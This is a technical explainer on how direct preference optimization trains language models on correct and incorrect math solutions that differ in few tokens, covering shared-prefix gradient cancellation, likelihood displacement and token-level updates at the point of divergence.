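# Direct preference optimization on correct and incorrect solutions that differ in only a few tokens

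## How DPO compares two solutions, and why solution pairs in arithmetic and logic are so alike

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a separate reward model on people's judgements and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

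Early applications of DPO were summaries and dialogue, where somebody has to judge which of two answers is better. Mathematics and logic are easier because a program can check the final answer, so a developer can generate thousands of preference pairs. A solution that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen solution, and one that doesn't becomes the rejected solution. The two are often nearly identical, differing only in one wrong number or one bad inference. Several research groups report that DPO works badly on such pairs and can even leave the correct solution less probable than it was before training. It is harder to say whether the similarity of the two texts causes this, and finding out requires tracking which tokens become more or less probable during training.

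### What goes into the loss

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words, numerals, punctuation marks. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

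Here π is the model, x is the prompt, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the answer y. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. Even a good answer has a tiny probability as a whole. If it has a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, its log-probability is about −10.5, which is a probability of about 0.00003. So the important thing is how training changes the log-probability, because its absolute value means little.

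DPO measures that change against a reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers). Three quantities follow, and everything later rests on them:

log-ratio of y = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

margin = log-ratio of the chosen solution − log-ratio of the rejected solution

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs. The trained model and the reference model are identical at the start, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The constant β comes from the older reinforcement-learning objective, where it set how strongly the model was penalized for drifting away from the reference model. In DPO it determines how large a margin a given loss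 requires. A loss of 0.1 on a pair requires a margin of about 4.5 when β is 0.5, and about 22.5 when β is 0.1.

The gradient, which tells the optimizer how to change the model's parameters, has a simple form:

gradient of the loss = −β σ(−β × margin) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

The optimizer steps against this gradient, so it moves the parameters in the direction that makes the chosen solution more probable and away from the direction that makes the rejected one more probable. The factor in front is a weight that starts at half of β, shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, and rises towards β for a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

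DPO gives the whole pair one weight, so a full stop in the rejected solution gets the same weight as the number that made the solution wrong. The bracketed term is a difference between two gradients, one for each solution, so when the solutions are alike, much of one gradient may cancel or work against the other.

### Both probabilities can fall while the loss improves

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, which is the correct solution's log-ratio minus the incorrect solution's. Suppose the reference model gives a correct solution a log-probability of −4 and an incorrect one −5. One training run moves them to −3 and −12, so the log-ratios are +1 and −7. A second run moves them to −6 and −15, so the log-ratios are −2 and −10. The margin is 8 in both runs, and with β at 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37. But the first run makes the correct solution 2.7 times as probable as before, while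 the second makes it 7.4 times less probable.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) considers the limiting case: as the probability of the rejected answer approaches zero, the margin grows without bound, whatever happens to the probability of the chosen one. It adds that the logarithm gives more weight to changes on the rejected side. Halving a probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes its logarithm by 0.69, while raising one from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by 0.02, so a small drop in the probability of an already unlikely answer can widen the margin considerably. If both answers lose probability, that probability must go to texts outside the pair.

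Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a decrease in both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers in the training set. They also use the term for a single pair whose chosen answer has lost probability. Displacement is benign if the texts that gain probability are as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

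Their smallest experiments, which trained models on one prompt at a time with one-token answers, show both harmless and harmful shifts in probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless because the tokens that gained most were lower-case "yes" and versions with a space in front, which mean the same thing. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained included forms of "Yes", which means the opposite. In a larger experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

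A correct worked solution can lose probability to another correct derivation, such as one that writes 12 × 7 for 7 × 12, or to a wrong number that appears in neither solution of the pair. The log-probability of the chosen solution falls in both cases, so we can't tell from the fall alone whether the model has become worse. Still, in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) include mathematics and coding among the settings where a fall is plainly unwelcome, because the chosen answers there may come from human demonstrations or a stronger model, and training is meant to make such answers more likely.

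The same group trained Mistral 7B with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, and found that the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries both fell while the margin between them widened. Two summaries of the same post usually differ a lot, so displacement is not limited to pairs that are nearly identical.

### One pair in three zones

To say how close two solutions are, most of this literature uses edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance: the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The unit can be the character or the token, and here it is the token. Take a problem whose correct solution reads "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 69. The answer is 69." The incorrect solution is the same text with 71 in place of 69. If each number, sign, word and full stop is one token, each solution has 17 tokens. (Real tokenizers cut text less tidily, and some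 split a number into several tokens.)

| Zone | Positions | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 1–10 | 7 × 12 = 84 . 84 − 15 = | 7 × 12 = 84 . 84 − 15 = |
| Point of divergence | 11 | 69 | 71 |
| Tail | 12–17 | . The answer is 69 . | . The answer is 71 . |

The shared prefix is the run of tokens at the start that is the same in both solutions. The point of divergence is the first position where the tokens differ, and the tail is everything after it. Two substitutions turn one solution into the other, so the edit distance is 2, or 0.12 when divided by the solution's length.

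Five of the six tokens in the tail are the same in both solutions, but their probabilities can differ because the model computes each one from all the preceding text, which includes 69 in one solution and 71 in the other. The edit distance between the solutions is 2, but the incorrect solution contains only one error, the statement that 84 − 15 is 71. After that statement, "The answer is 71" is the consistent way to finish.

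The edit distance also doesn't show where the error is. If the error is in the multiplication instead, the incorrect solution reads "7 × 12 = 82. 82 − 15 = 67. The answer is 67." It still contains only one mistake, with correct arithmetic after it, but the shared prefix is now 4 tokens long, the tail has 12, and the edit distance has doubled to 4. If the solution gets all the arithmetic right but miscopies the result in the last sentence, the prefix grows to 15 tokens, the distance falls to 1, and the tail is just the full stop. Dividing the distance by length adds another distortion, because two substitutions give 0.12 in this 17-token solution but would give 0.01 in one of 200 tokens.

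Two answers can also be near or far in probability, measured by the gap between the log-probabilities that the reference model assigns to them. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a measure of the quality of preference pairs, distinguishes this gap from edit distance. Very different texts can be about equally probable. Conversely, the two solutions above are close in wording but may be far apart in probability, because a model that can subtract will assign a very low probability to 71 after "84 − 15 =".

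### How such pairs come about

Paired solutions in mathematics are alike partly because of the subject. Builders of preference data usually sample several answers to each prompt, score them, and keep the best and the worst. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *As Simple as Fine-tuning* that the logic of a math problem leaves little room for variety, so these two answers are often very similar and sometimes differ in a single token. They cite the public dataset distilabel-math-preference-dpo as an example. This is better evidence that such pairs exist than that they are common, which would be better supported by a distribution of the distances between paired answers.

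Templates also make solutions more alike. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), every sampled solution starts with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:", which guarantees a shared prefix. In *MDPO* (Lin, 2025), the model puts a numbered label before each step. Outside mathematics, the extreme case is machine-readable output. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains models to extract information as JSON records, where the brackets, field names and punctuation are the same in any valid answer and only a label or a link may be wrong. The paper calls this a "low-edit-distance regime".

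Many of the errors are also small. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o find and classify the first error in each failed solution on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. For Qwen2-7B, about 75% were slips inside an otherwise sensible step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a dropped term. The share was 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Ministral-8B. (In a hand check of 50 classifications, 46 were right.) *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, in which the solution writes "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4) instead of 12 − 4 and gets 32 instead of 8. But a small first error does not guarantee a small distance between the correct and incorrect solutions, because everything after it may change.

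When a logic task asks whether a conclusion follows, the rejected solution may be identical to the chosen one except that "True" is changed to "False". The closest experimental example is a set of sentiment pairs that Yuan and colleagues built to study this situation. The chosen answer is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected answer replaces "positive" with "negative", so the edit distance is 1. *Self-Explore* (2024) notes that when a task has only a few possible answers, picking the right one does not guarantee sound reasoning, so a chosen solution may have a correct label but a flawed argument. This seems rare with open-ended numerical answers. Lu and colleagues examined 87 solutions that reached the right result and found errors in 2 of their 369 steps.

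Many close pairs are made deliberately. To make the comparison only about the error, Xu and colleagues take a correct solution and prompt the same model to introduce errors one step at a time by replacing a number, swapping two terms or deleting one, with the instruction "Do not state that errors have been made." An edit changes around ten tokens per step. They then discard any pair of steps whose Levenshtein distance exceeds a threshold, and they tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2. If these are fractions of length in tokens, changing one number in "84 − 15 = 69." gives a distance of 0.17, which would pass only the loosest threshold because the step is so short.

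Pairs can also be made by starting with a wrong answer and correcting it. Lin has GPT-4 find and correct the first step with a calculation error in a wrong solution, then pairs the two versions of that step. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) extends the idea to ordinary prompts by having a second model revise a losing answer as little as possible and using the revision as the chosen answer. The resulting pairs were much closer in edit distance and token overlap than those in three comparable datasets. Fodeh and colleagues count which labels the model itself confuses on held-out data and swap in a label it is likely to pick by mistake.

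A last method is to let the model make its own mistake from a correct start. Lu and colleagues cut a correct solution at a random step and have the model continue from there at a raised temperature, which makes sampling more random. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step to at most 1.4, because starting high produced garbled text. They repeat this until a continuation ends in a wrong answer. As Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GAW-PO*, Step-DPO finds the first incorrect step in a wrong solution and contrasts a correct and an incorrect continuation of the steps before it. Lin finds the bad step by sampling continuations after each successive step of a wrong solution and looking for the step that raises the share of wrong endings.

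Pairs from this route share a long prefix but can differ in any way after it, so their edit distance can be large even when the prefix covers most of the solution. A long shared prefix doesn't guarantee few edits, though the running example happens to have both.

### Pairs the picture does not fit

Many pairs of correct and incorrect solutions look nothing like the running example. Lu and colleagues stress that a problem can have many valid solution paths and many ways to go wrong, and two independently sampled solutions can differ from the first sentence. *ChainPrune* (2026) prints a pair for the equation 3^(x²+4x+4) = 9^(x+2) in which one text opens with "Alright, so I have this equation to solve" and the other with "To solve the equation". Both go on to say that the two sides should have the same base. The training in that paper rewards short reasoning, so the pair does not contrast a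 correct solution with an incorrect one, but it shows that the same step can be worded differently. Edit distance counts this rewording as a difference even though the mathematics is the same.

Two solutions can also diverge before either contains an error. Xu and colleagues reproduce two solutions to the problem of maximizing 4(x + 7)(2 − x), one by Qwen2-7B-Instruct and one by the same model after their training. Both begin with the same long sentence. Then one has the heading "Step 1: Expand the function", and the other has "First, let's expand the function". Neither has a mistake at this point. The original model then gets every sign wrong in the expansion and ends with −81 instead of 81. In a training pair like this one, the first differing token would be a matter of formatting.

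Some recipes routinely produce pairs of solutions that differ in many tokens. In *InfiAlign* (2025), the chosen solutions come from strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and the rejected ones are wrong answers from the weaker model being trained. Because the two solutions come from different models, there is little reason to expect them to share a substantial prefix.

### The claim

The claim that DPO is especially likely to do harm when the two answers in a pair are similar goes back to the 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues. That paper introduced DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO with a penalty that applies when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. As Yuan and colleagues restate the claim, the log-probability of the chosen answer falls during DPO when the edit distances within the pairs are small. Others have since repeated it, often as settled background.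 Dutulescu and colleagues call the fall a known side effect, "in particular when the two responses differ in only a few tokens". Xu and colleagues built near-identical pairs on purpose and added a safeguard to their loss because such pairs can easily make the correct solutions less likely. *Self-Explore* pairs the correct and incorrect solutions with the largest edit distance between them, citing Pal and colleagues as the reason.

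Mao and colleagues offer a different account of why closeness might hurt, based on the weight in the gradient. In their example, the model gives the correct number a probability of 0.8 and the incorrect one 0.05. The rest of the text is nearly the same, so these two probabilities account for about all the difference between the solutions. They put the gap at 1.2, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio; the natural logarithm is 2.8. Multiplying that by a β of 0.1 gives 0.28, which lowers the factor σ in the weight only from 0.50 to 0.43, so training keeps pushing the rejected solution down. The example leaves out the reference model; if that model already favoured the correct number, the margin is even smaller. On this account, a close pair causes trouble because it offers few places to build up a margin, which is a separate issue from what happens to the tokens in the tail.

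Showing that DPO is especially harmful on near-identical solutions requires a comparison with more distant pairs under the same model, β and length of training. A drop in the probability of the chosen solutions is weak evidence by itself, because chosen answers lose probability on summaries too. "Harm" can also mean either that correct solutions become less probable or that the model solves fewer problems. A correct solution can become less probable while the model solves as many problems as before, or more, if the probability has moved to other correct solutions.

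## The shared prefix: why its gradient cancels exactly

In the running example, the correct and incorrect solutions both begin "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 =". DPO raises the probability of the correct solution relative to the incorrect one, so it pushes the probability of these ten tokens up as part of the correct solution and down by exactly the same amount as part of the incorrect one.

To see why, call the shared prefix p, the rest of the chosen solution a, and the rest of the rejected solution b. The log-probability of a solution is a sum over its tokens, so it can be split at any point:

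log π(chosen | x) = log π(p | x) + log π(a | x, p)

log π(rejected | x) = log π(p | x) + log π(b | x, p)

The reference model's log-probabilities split in the same way. Each solution's log-ratio is therefore the log-ratio of p plus the log-ratio of the rest, and p drops out of the margin:

margin = (log-ratio of p + log-ratio of a) − (log-ratio of p + log-ratio of b) = log-ratio of a − log-ratio of b

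The log-ratio of p is the same in both brackets because, under causal masking, the model computes each token's probability only from the tokens before it. Typical DPO code runs the prompt through the model twice, once with each answer, even though the prompt's activations are the same both times. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) saves computation by running the prompt only once. The same reasoning applies to an opening that both answers share.

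What remains is the margin of a different training pair, whose prompt is x followed by p and whose two answers are a and b. The two margins are equal for every setting of the parameters, so the losses and their gradients are equal too, including the weight in front of the gradient. Training on the two 17-token solutions is the same as giving the model the problem with "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 =" already written and training it to prefer "69. The answer is 69." to "71. The answer is 71." (Small differences can arise in practice. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, can treat the two copies of the prefix differently, and a tokenizer may cut the text differently at the new boundary.)

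Fodeh and colleagues derive the same result from the gradient. Until the two outputs first differ or one ends, their tokens and contexts are identical, so their gradient terms cancel. In the running example, the terms for 10 of the 17 tokens cancel.

A shared prefix lowers a pair's normalized edit distance without changing how DPO trains on the pair, which is a problem for using that distance to measure how risky the pair is. The two full solutions have a distance of 2/17, or 0.12. Moving the prefix into the prompt raises the distance to 2/7, or 0.29, but DPO makes exactly the same updates.

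### Does DPO punish the correct steps before an error?

When the correct and incorrect solutions open with the same tokens, the same parameters produce the scores in both copies, and the gradients from the two copies add up to zero at those parameters. A common objection to DPO in mathematics, that rejecting a whole solution also penalizes the correct steps before the mistake, does not account for this cancellation. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the objection to Step-DPO, which trains on the first incorrect step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general version, that every token gets a gradient and DPO lowers the probability of the rejected tokens. Its formula is for the scores at a single position in one solution, so it is correct for that solution alone but does not include the gradient from the other copy.

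The gradient cancels exactly only over an opening that both solutions share word for word. When the correct steps are worded differently, DPO can push down a correct step. Suppose the correct solution begins "7 × 12 = 84" and the incorrect one reads "12 × 7 = 84. 84 − 15 = 71." They differ at the first token, so there is no shared prefix, and DPO pushes down "12 × 7 = 84" even though it is correct. DPO also pushes up "7 × 12 = 84", which may offset some of the damage because the two statements are so similar, but the effects are not guaranteed to cancel. Even an extra "First," at the start of one solution is enough to break the exact cancellation.

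Step-DPO puts the correct steps into the prompt and applies the ordinary DPO loss to the next step. If the full solutions already shared those steps word for word, moving them into the prompt has no effect. Training changes because Step-DPO drops everything after the contrasted step. In the running example, the pair would shrink to "69." against "71.", without the final sentence. If the original solutions were worded differently, Step-DPO also replaces their separate openings with a common one. Both are changes to the data, which fits the remark in *Full-Step-DPO* that the method "resembles more of a data construction method".

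The same goes for Lu and colleagues' pairs, in which the incorrect solution copies the first steps of the correct one. Under plain DPO, the gradient is the same whether the training code scores the copied steps or treats them as part of the prompt.

### Masking the prefix

Some developers mask the shared prefix, leaving its tokens out of the loss. In plain DPO this subtracts the same amount from both log-ratios, so the margin and the gradient stay the same.

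In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used such a mask when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason at length. They generated solutions by tree search, which grows many continuations from common beginnings, so correct and incorrect solutions often open with the same tokens. They thought too much overlap can degrade DPO, so they paired each correct solution with an incorrect one that shared as little of its opening as possible. They then masked any remaining shared prefix, as training code does with padding, to focus training on the parts that differ.

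Whether the mask could have had any effect depends on the rest of the loss. Yin and colleagues added their changes one at a time, and by the time they added the mask, the loss had two parts. One was conservative DPO, which allows for a small probability ε that the labels are the wrong way round:

conservative DPO loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(β × margin) − ε log σ(−β × margin)

Both terms depend only on the margin, so the prefix cancels as it does in plain DPO. The other part was a supervised fine-tuning loss with a weight of 1, which is not computed from the margin. If this loss is computed on the chosen solution, as is usual in such combinations, it raises the probability of the whole solution, including the shared prefix.

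The mask can therefore affect training only through the imitation loss. If it covers only the preference loss, it has no effect. If it also covers the imitation loss, the model is no longer trained to imitate the shared openings, and the remaining tokens gain weight if that loss is averaged over tokens. The paper describes the mask as a change to the DPO loss but also says that the shared tokens no longer contribute to the gradient, which would require masking both losses.

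| Benchmark | Score before adding the mask (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| Following instructions, Chinese | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Following instructions, English | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Following instructions, other languages | 78.1 | 79.1 |

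Four scores rose and three fell. The gain on MATH is 12 problems out of 500, and the loss on AIME is about one problem out of 60. The share of problems on which the model never reached an answer fell from 8.6% to 5.8% on MATH but rose from 31.7% to 38.3% on AIME. With one score per setting, differences this small could easily be chance, though the gain on Blocksworld is larger. The gains cannot come from removing a harmful DPO signal on the shared prefix, because the prefix's gradient already cancels exactly.

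Choosing incorrect solutions that share only a short prefix with the correct ones, however, could well affect training, because it changes which texts DPO compares and how much text follows the point of divergence.

### Losses in which the prefix does not cancel

Yuan and colleagues provide a simple way to check other preference losses. They write the direction of each update as a weighted difference:

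d_w × ∇ log π(chosen) − d_l × ∇ log π(rejected)

The gradient of a shared prefix appears in both terms with a net weight of d_w − d_l, so it cancels only if the two weights are equal, as they are in DPO and R-DPO. R-DPO is a variant that corrects for differences in length by adding to the margin an amount that does not depend on the model's parameters.

SimPO, another variant, corrects for length differently. It drops the reference model and divides the log-probability of each solution by its number of tokens, which makes the net weight on the prefix proportional to

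1 / (length of the chosen solution) − 1 / (length of the rejected solution)

The net weight is zero when both solutions have 17 tokens, as in the running example. If the correct solution adds a sentence checking its result and reaches 25 tokens, the net weight becomes 1/25 − 1/17, or about −0.019, and SimPO pushes down the probabilities of the ten shared tokens. The push on each of them is nearly half as strong as the upward push on each later token of the correct solution, which has a weight of 0.04. If the correct solution were the shorter one, SimPO would push the shared tokens' probabilities up.

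So the objection that training punishes correct early steps holds for SimPO when the correct solution is longer, even if the two solutions open identically. Correct solutions may often be longer where they include checks and incorrect ones stop early. Yuan and colleagues note that TRL, a widely used training library, also averages over tokens in its version of IPO, a preference loss based on squared error. The same argument applies to that version.

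The shared prefix's gradient also doesn't cancel when the loss includes a separate term for the chosen answer. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), for example, adds an imitation term much like the one in *Marco-o1 v2*. This term makes d_w larger than d_l, so the shared prefix becomes more probable, as it would in supervised fine-tuning. The DPO-Positive penalty has the same effect while it is active, and so does giving shared tokens a lower weight only in the rejected solution.

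### Why the prefix can still drift

Although the DPO loss does not directly raise or lower the prefix's probability, that probability can still change during training. Suppose the ten opening tokens in the running example end up with a combined log-ratio of −2. Both solutions are then about seven times less probable than they would be with an unchanged prefix, but the margin is the same, so the loss does not directly raise the prefix's probability again.

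The prefix's probability changes because the model uses the same parameters at every position. An update meant to separate 69 from 71 also changes how the model computes the tokens before them. Moving the prefix into the prompt doesn't prevent this, because the later tokens depend on the prefix's activations, and the gradient flows back through those activations.

Yuan and colleagues analyse two simplified models of how a DPO step affects the probability of the shared prefix. In the first, each position has its own adjustable scores, and the step leaves the prefix's probability unchanged. This is because the model assumes that different positions share no parameters, which is not true of a real language model. In the second, the prefix's probability can change. All positions share one trainable output layer, the rest of the network is frozen, and the preferred and rejected answers differ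 only in their last token.

To apply the second model to the running example, suppose that the solutions stop at 69 and 71. The output layer holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the product of its vector with the hidden state, the network's internal summary of the text so far. Call the hidden state at the point of divergence h. The DPO step adds a multiple of h to the vector for 69 and subtracts the same multiple from the vector for 71. At an earlier position i, with hidden state hᵢ, the gradients in the paper imply that the log-probability of the correct token changes in proportion to

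(hᵢ · h) × [Pᵢ(71) − Pᵢ(69)]

Here Pᵢ is the model's probability for each number at that position, and the formula applies when the correct token is neither 69 nor 71. The probability of an equals sign in the prefix will hardly change, because neither number was likely to appear there. The probability of the correct token after "7 × 12 =" could change more, because a number is likely there.

The effect can be much larger if the wrong token also occurs in the prefix. Suppose the incorrect solution writes 84 − 15 = 84. DPO then lowers the score of 84, which also makes the correct 84 after "7 × 12 =" less probable if the hidden states at the two positions are similar. The fall is proportional to (hᵢ · h) × [1 − Pᵢ(84) + Pᵢ(69)], so it is small if the model was almost certain of 84 and larger if it was unsure.

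These changes add up over the prefix. Yuan and colleagues show that if their sum is larger than the direct effect at the differing token, both solutions become more likely or both become less likely. They argue that this happens more often with a long prefix because there are more terms to add. But the terms can have different signs and offset one another, and their sentiment experiments mainly varied the text after the differing word. Real training also changes the other layers. The analysis shows how a prefix can drift, but it doesn't measure how far the prefix drifts in practice.

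Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured drift on shared text in *TD-DPO*. They trained models for dialogue with autistic children, using 912 pairs in which one reply went along with a child's mistake or evasion and the other did not. They compared token probabilities in reference replies before and after training. Plain DPO changed the probabilities of shared tokens more than their own method did, while the two methods changed those of edited tokens by about the same amount. However, they counted any stretch of text that occurs in both replies as shared, including text after the first difference, where the gradients need not cancel. Their result therefore shows that shared wording drifts under DPO, but not how much of the drift was in the shared prefix.

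A shared prefix may also need improvement that DPO does not provide. Fodeh and colleagues point out that when the model is unsure of a correct token before the point of divergence, the gradients that could have raised that token's probability cancel. Suppose the reference model gives 84 a probability of only 0.6 after "7 × 12 =". Training on the running example teaches the model to subtract correctly after it has written 84, but does not directly help with the multiplication, which the model still gets wrong about four times in ten.

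Other pairs can make up for this. If the developer samples solutions from the model itself, some will contain the wrong product, and pairing one of these with a correct solution makes the two diverge at the multiplication. The gap is more serious when the developer creates errors by editing correct solutions, because a token the model is unsure about gets direct training only if some edit changes it or an earlier token. Fodeh and colleagues build many of their pairs this way, and their method adds a separate term that raises the probability of correct tokens the model is unsure about.

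## The point of divergence: how the update concentrates on one token

After the shared prefix "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 =", the correct solution continues with 69 and the incorrect one with 71. Because the preceding text is the same, the model computes a single set of scores for the next token, and both solutions contribute to the update of those scores. This is the only position in the pair where DPO compares two different tokens in the same context.

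### The push on the two scores

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The log-probability of 69 therefore depends on every logit:

gradient of log π(69) with respect to the logit of token v = [1 if v is 69, otherwise 0] − π(v)

The formula for 71 has the same form. DPO subtracts the second gradient from the first, and the π(v) terms drop out because they are the same in both. Suppose the model gives 69 a probability of 0.5, 71 a probability of 0.2, and all other tokens 0.3 between them:

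| Logit | Gradient of log π(69) | Gradient of log π(71) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 71 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −1 |
| All others together | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The difference is +1 on the chosen token and −1 on the rejected one, whatever their current probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning on the correct solution, the push on the logit of 69 is 1 − π(69), which shrinks to 0.01 once the model gives 69 a probability of 0.99. DPO's push on 69 is still 1 at that point, and its push on 71 is still −1 even if the probability of 71 has fallen to one in a million. Only the weight in front of the gradient, β σ(−β × margin), can shrink DPO's update toward zero.

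If DPO could adjust these logits directly, a small step of size δ would change the log-probability of 69 by δ × [1 − π(69) + π(71)]. In the example, the log-probability of 69 changes by +0.7δ, that of 71 by −1.3δ, and that of every other token by −0.3δ. The expression for 69 can't be negative, so in this simplified setting 69 never loses probability. Yuan and colleagues derive the same expression for the chosen token in their appendix, but their main text swaps the two probabilities.

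### How much margin one token has to supply

In DPO, σ(β × margin) is the modelled probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer. For this probability to reach 0.9, β × margin must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. With β at 0.1, the margin must be about 22 nats (units of natural logarithm).

Suppose the two solutions end at 69 and 71, so the whole margin must come from this position. The odds of 69 over 71 must then grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. If the solutions differed in 100 tokens that contributed equally to the margin, each would need to contribute only 0.22 nats, which multiplies its odds by 1.25.

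| β | Margin for a preference of 0.9 (nats) | Growth in odds if one token supplies it | Growth per token if 100 tokens share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43.9 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 3.5 billion | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 81 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 9 | 1.02 |

Most of this growth must come from lowering the probability of the incorrect number, 71. If the correct number, 69, starts at a probability of 0.5, its probability can at most double, which adds 0.69 nats. The other 21.3 nats must come from 71. If 71 started at 0.05, it would have to fall to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The imbalance is greater with a better starting model, because if 69 already has a probability of 0.9, raising it can add only 0.1 nats.

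Real training runs usually stop long before one token has moved this far. Yuan and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, a DPO step widens the margin in proportion to the squared length of the difference between the two solutions' gradients. That difference tends to be small when the solutions share most of their text, so the margin grows slowly and the weight stays near its starting value. Suppose a close pair has a margin of 2 nats and a more distant pair in the same batch has a margin of 22. With β at 0.1, the weight is 0.45β for the close pair and 0.10β for the distant one, so training weights the close pair four and a half times as heavily. This difference is a practical consequence of Mao and colleagues' argument that a close pair has few places to build up a margin.

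β also multiplies the whole gradient, so a smaller β might seem to make training gentler. But common optimizers such as RMSProp divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which largely cancels a constant factor. What remains is β's effect on when the push fades, and a smaller β makes it fade later.

This matters most for methods that compare single steps, such as Step-DPO, where the whole margin must come from the tokens of one step. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a Step-DPO run on pairs of reasoning chains that diverge at one step, with the chain that stays correct through that step as the chosen one. The run used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Both settings match those of the second phase of the paper's own method, so they were probably not tuned for step-level pairs. Razin and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues also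 use a β of 0.1, but on complete answers. For two steps that differ in 20 tokens, a β of 0.1 means that each token's odds must triple to reach a modelled preference of 0.9. If the steps differ in one number, or if the pair consists of single tokens, as in pivotal token search, the odds must again rise by a factor of 3.5 billion.

The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that Wu and colleagues found smaller values of β work better when the answers in a pair differ little, although one might expect close pairs to need a larger β. Their method, β-DPO, adjusts β for each training batch according to the quality of its data. A small difference in this sense need not mean few edits, since two equally good answers can share hardly any wording. The finding is also consistent with the arithmetic. A small β keeps the update going, which helps if the model can still learn from the pair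 and hurts if the update starts to damage other tokens.

### Whether the chosen token can lose probability

Two theoretical results appear to conflict on what the push does to the correct number. The first is Theorem 1 of Yuan and colleagues. They consider one-token answers and again train only the output layer, with the hidden state h frozen. They assume the model initially spreads its probability evenly over M tokens.

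Their proof uses the gradient inner product, which measures how much raising the probability of one answer also raises that of the other. Here it is −(1/M) × (h · h), so raising the probability of 69 lowers that of 71. The squared length of each answer's gradient is ((M − 1)/M) × (h · h). A DPO step raises the log-probability of the chosen token in proportion to the squared length minus the inner product, which equals h · h, and lowers that of the rejected token by the same amount.

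The assumption of even probabilities is unnecessary. Razin and colleagues prove that with a frozen hidden state, DPO on a single pair of one-token answers never lowers the chosen token's probability during training. They use this to challenge Ren and Sutherland's hypothesis that likelihood displacement comes from a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely token mainly raises the probabilities of the tokens that are already the most probable. In this setting, the upward push on the chosen token counteracts the effect, just as the π(v) terms cancelled in the first table.

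The second result, Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues, concerns training in which the hidden state can move as well. They treat h as a set of freely adjustable numbers, which is a simplification, but closer to ordinary training than freezing it. Writing W₆₉ and W₇₁ for the two tokens' output vectors, and W̄ for the average of all output vectors weighted by their current probabilities, their formula can be rearranged so that the log-probability of 69 changes in proportion to

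(h · h) × [1 − π(69) + π(71)] + (W₆₉ − W̄) · (W₆₉ − W₇₁)

The first term comes from changing the output vectors and is never negative. The second comes from moving the hidden state in the direction W₆₉ − W₇₁ and can be negative.

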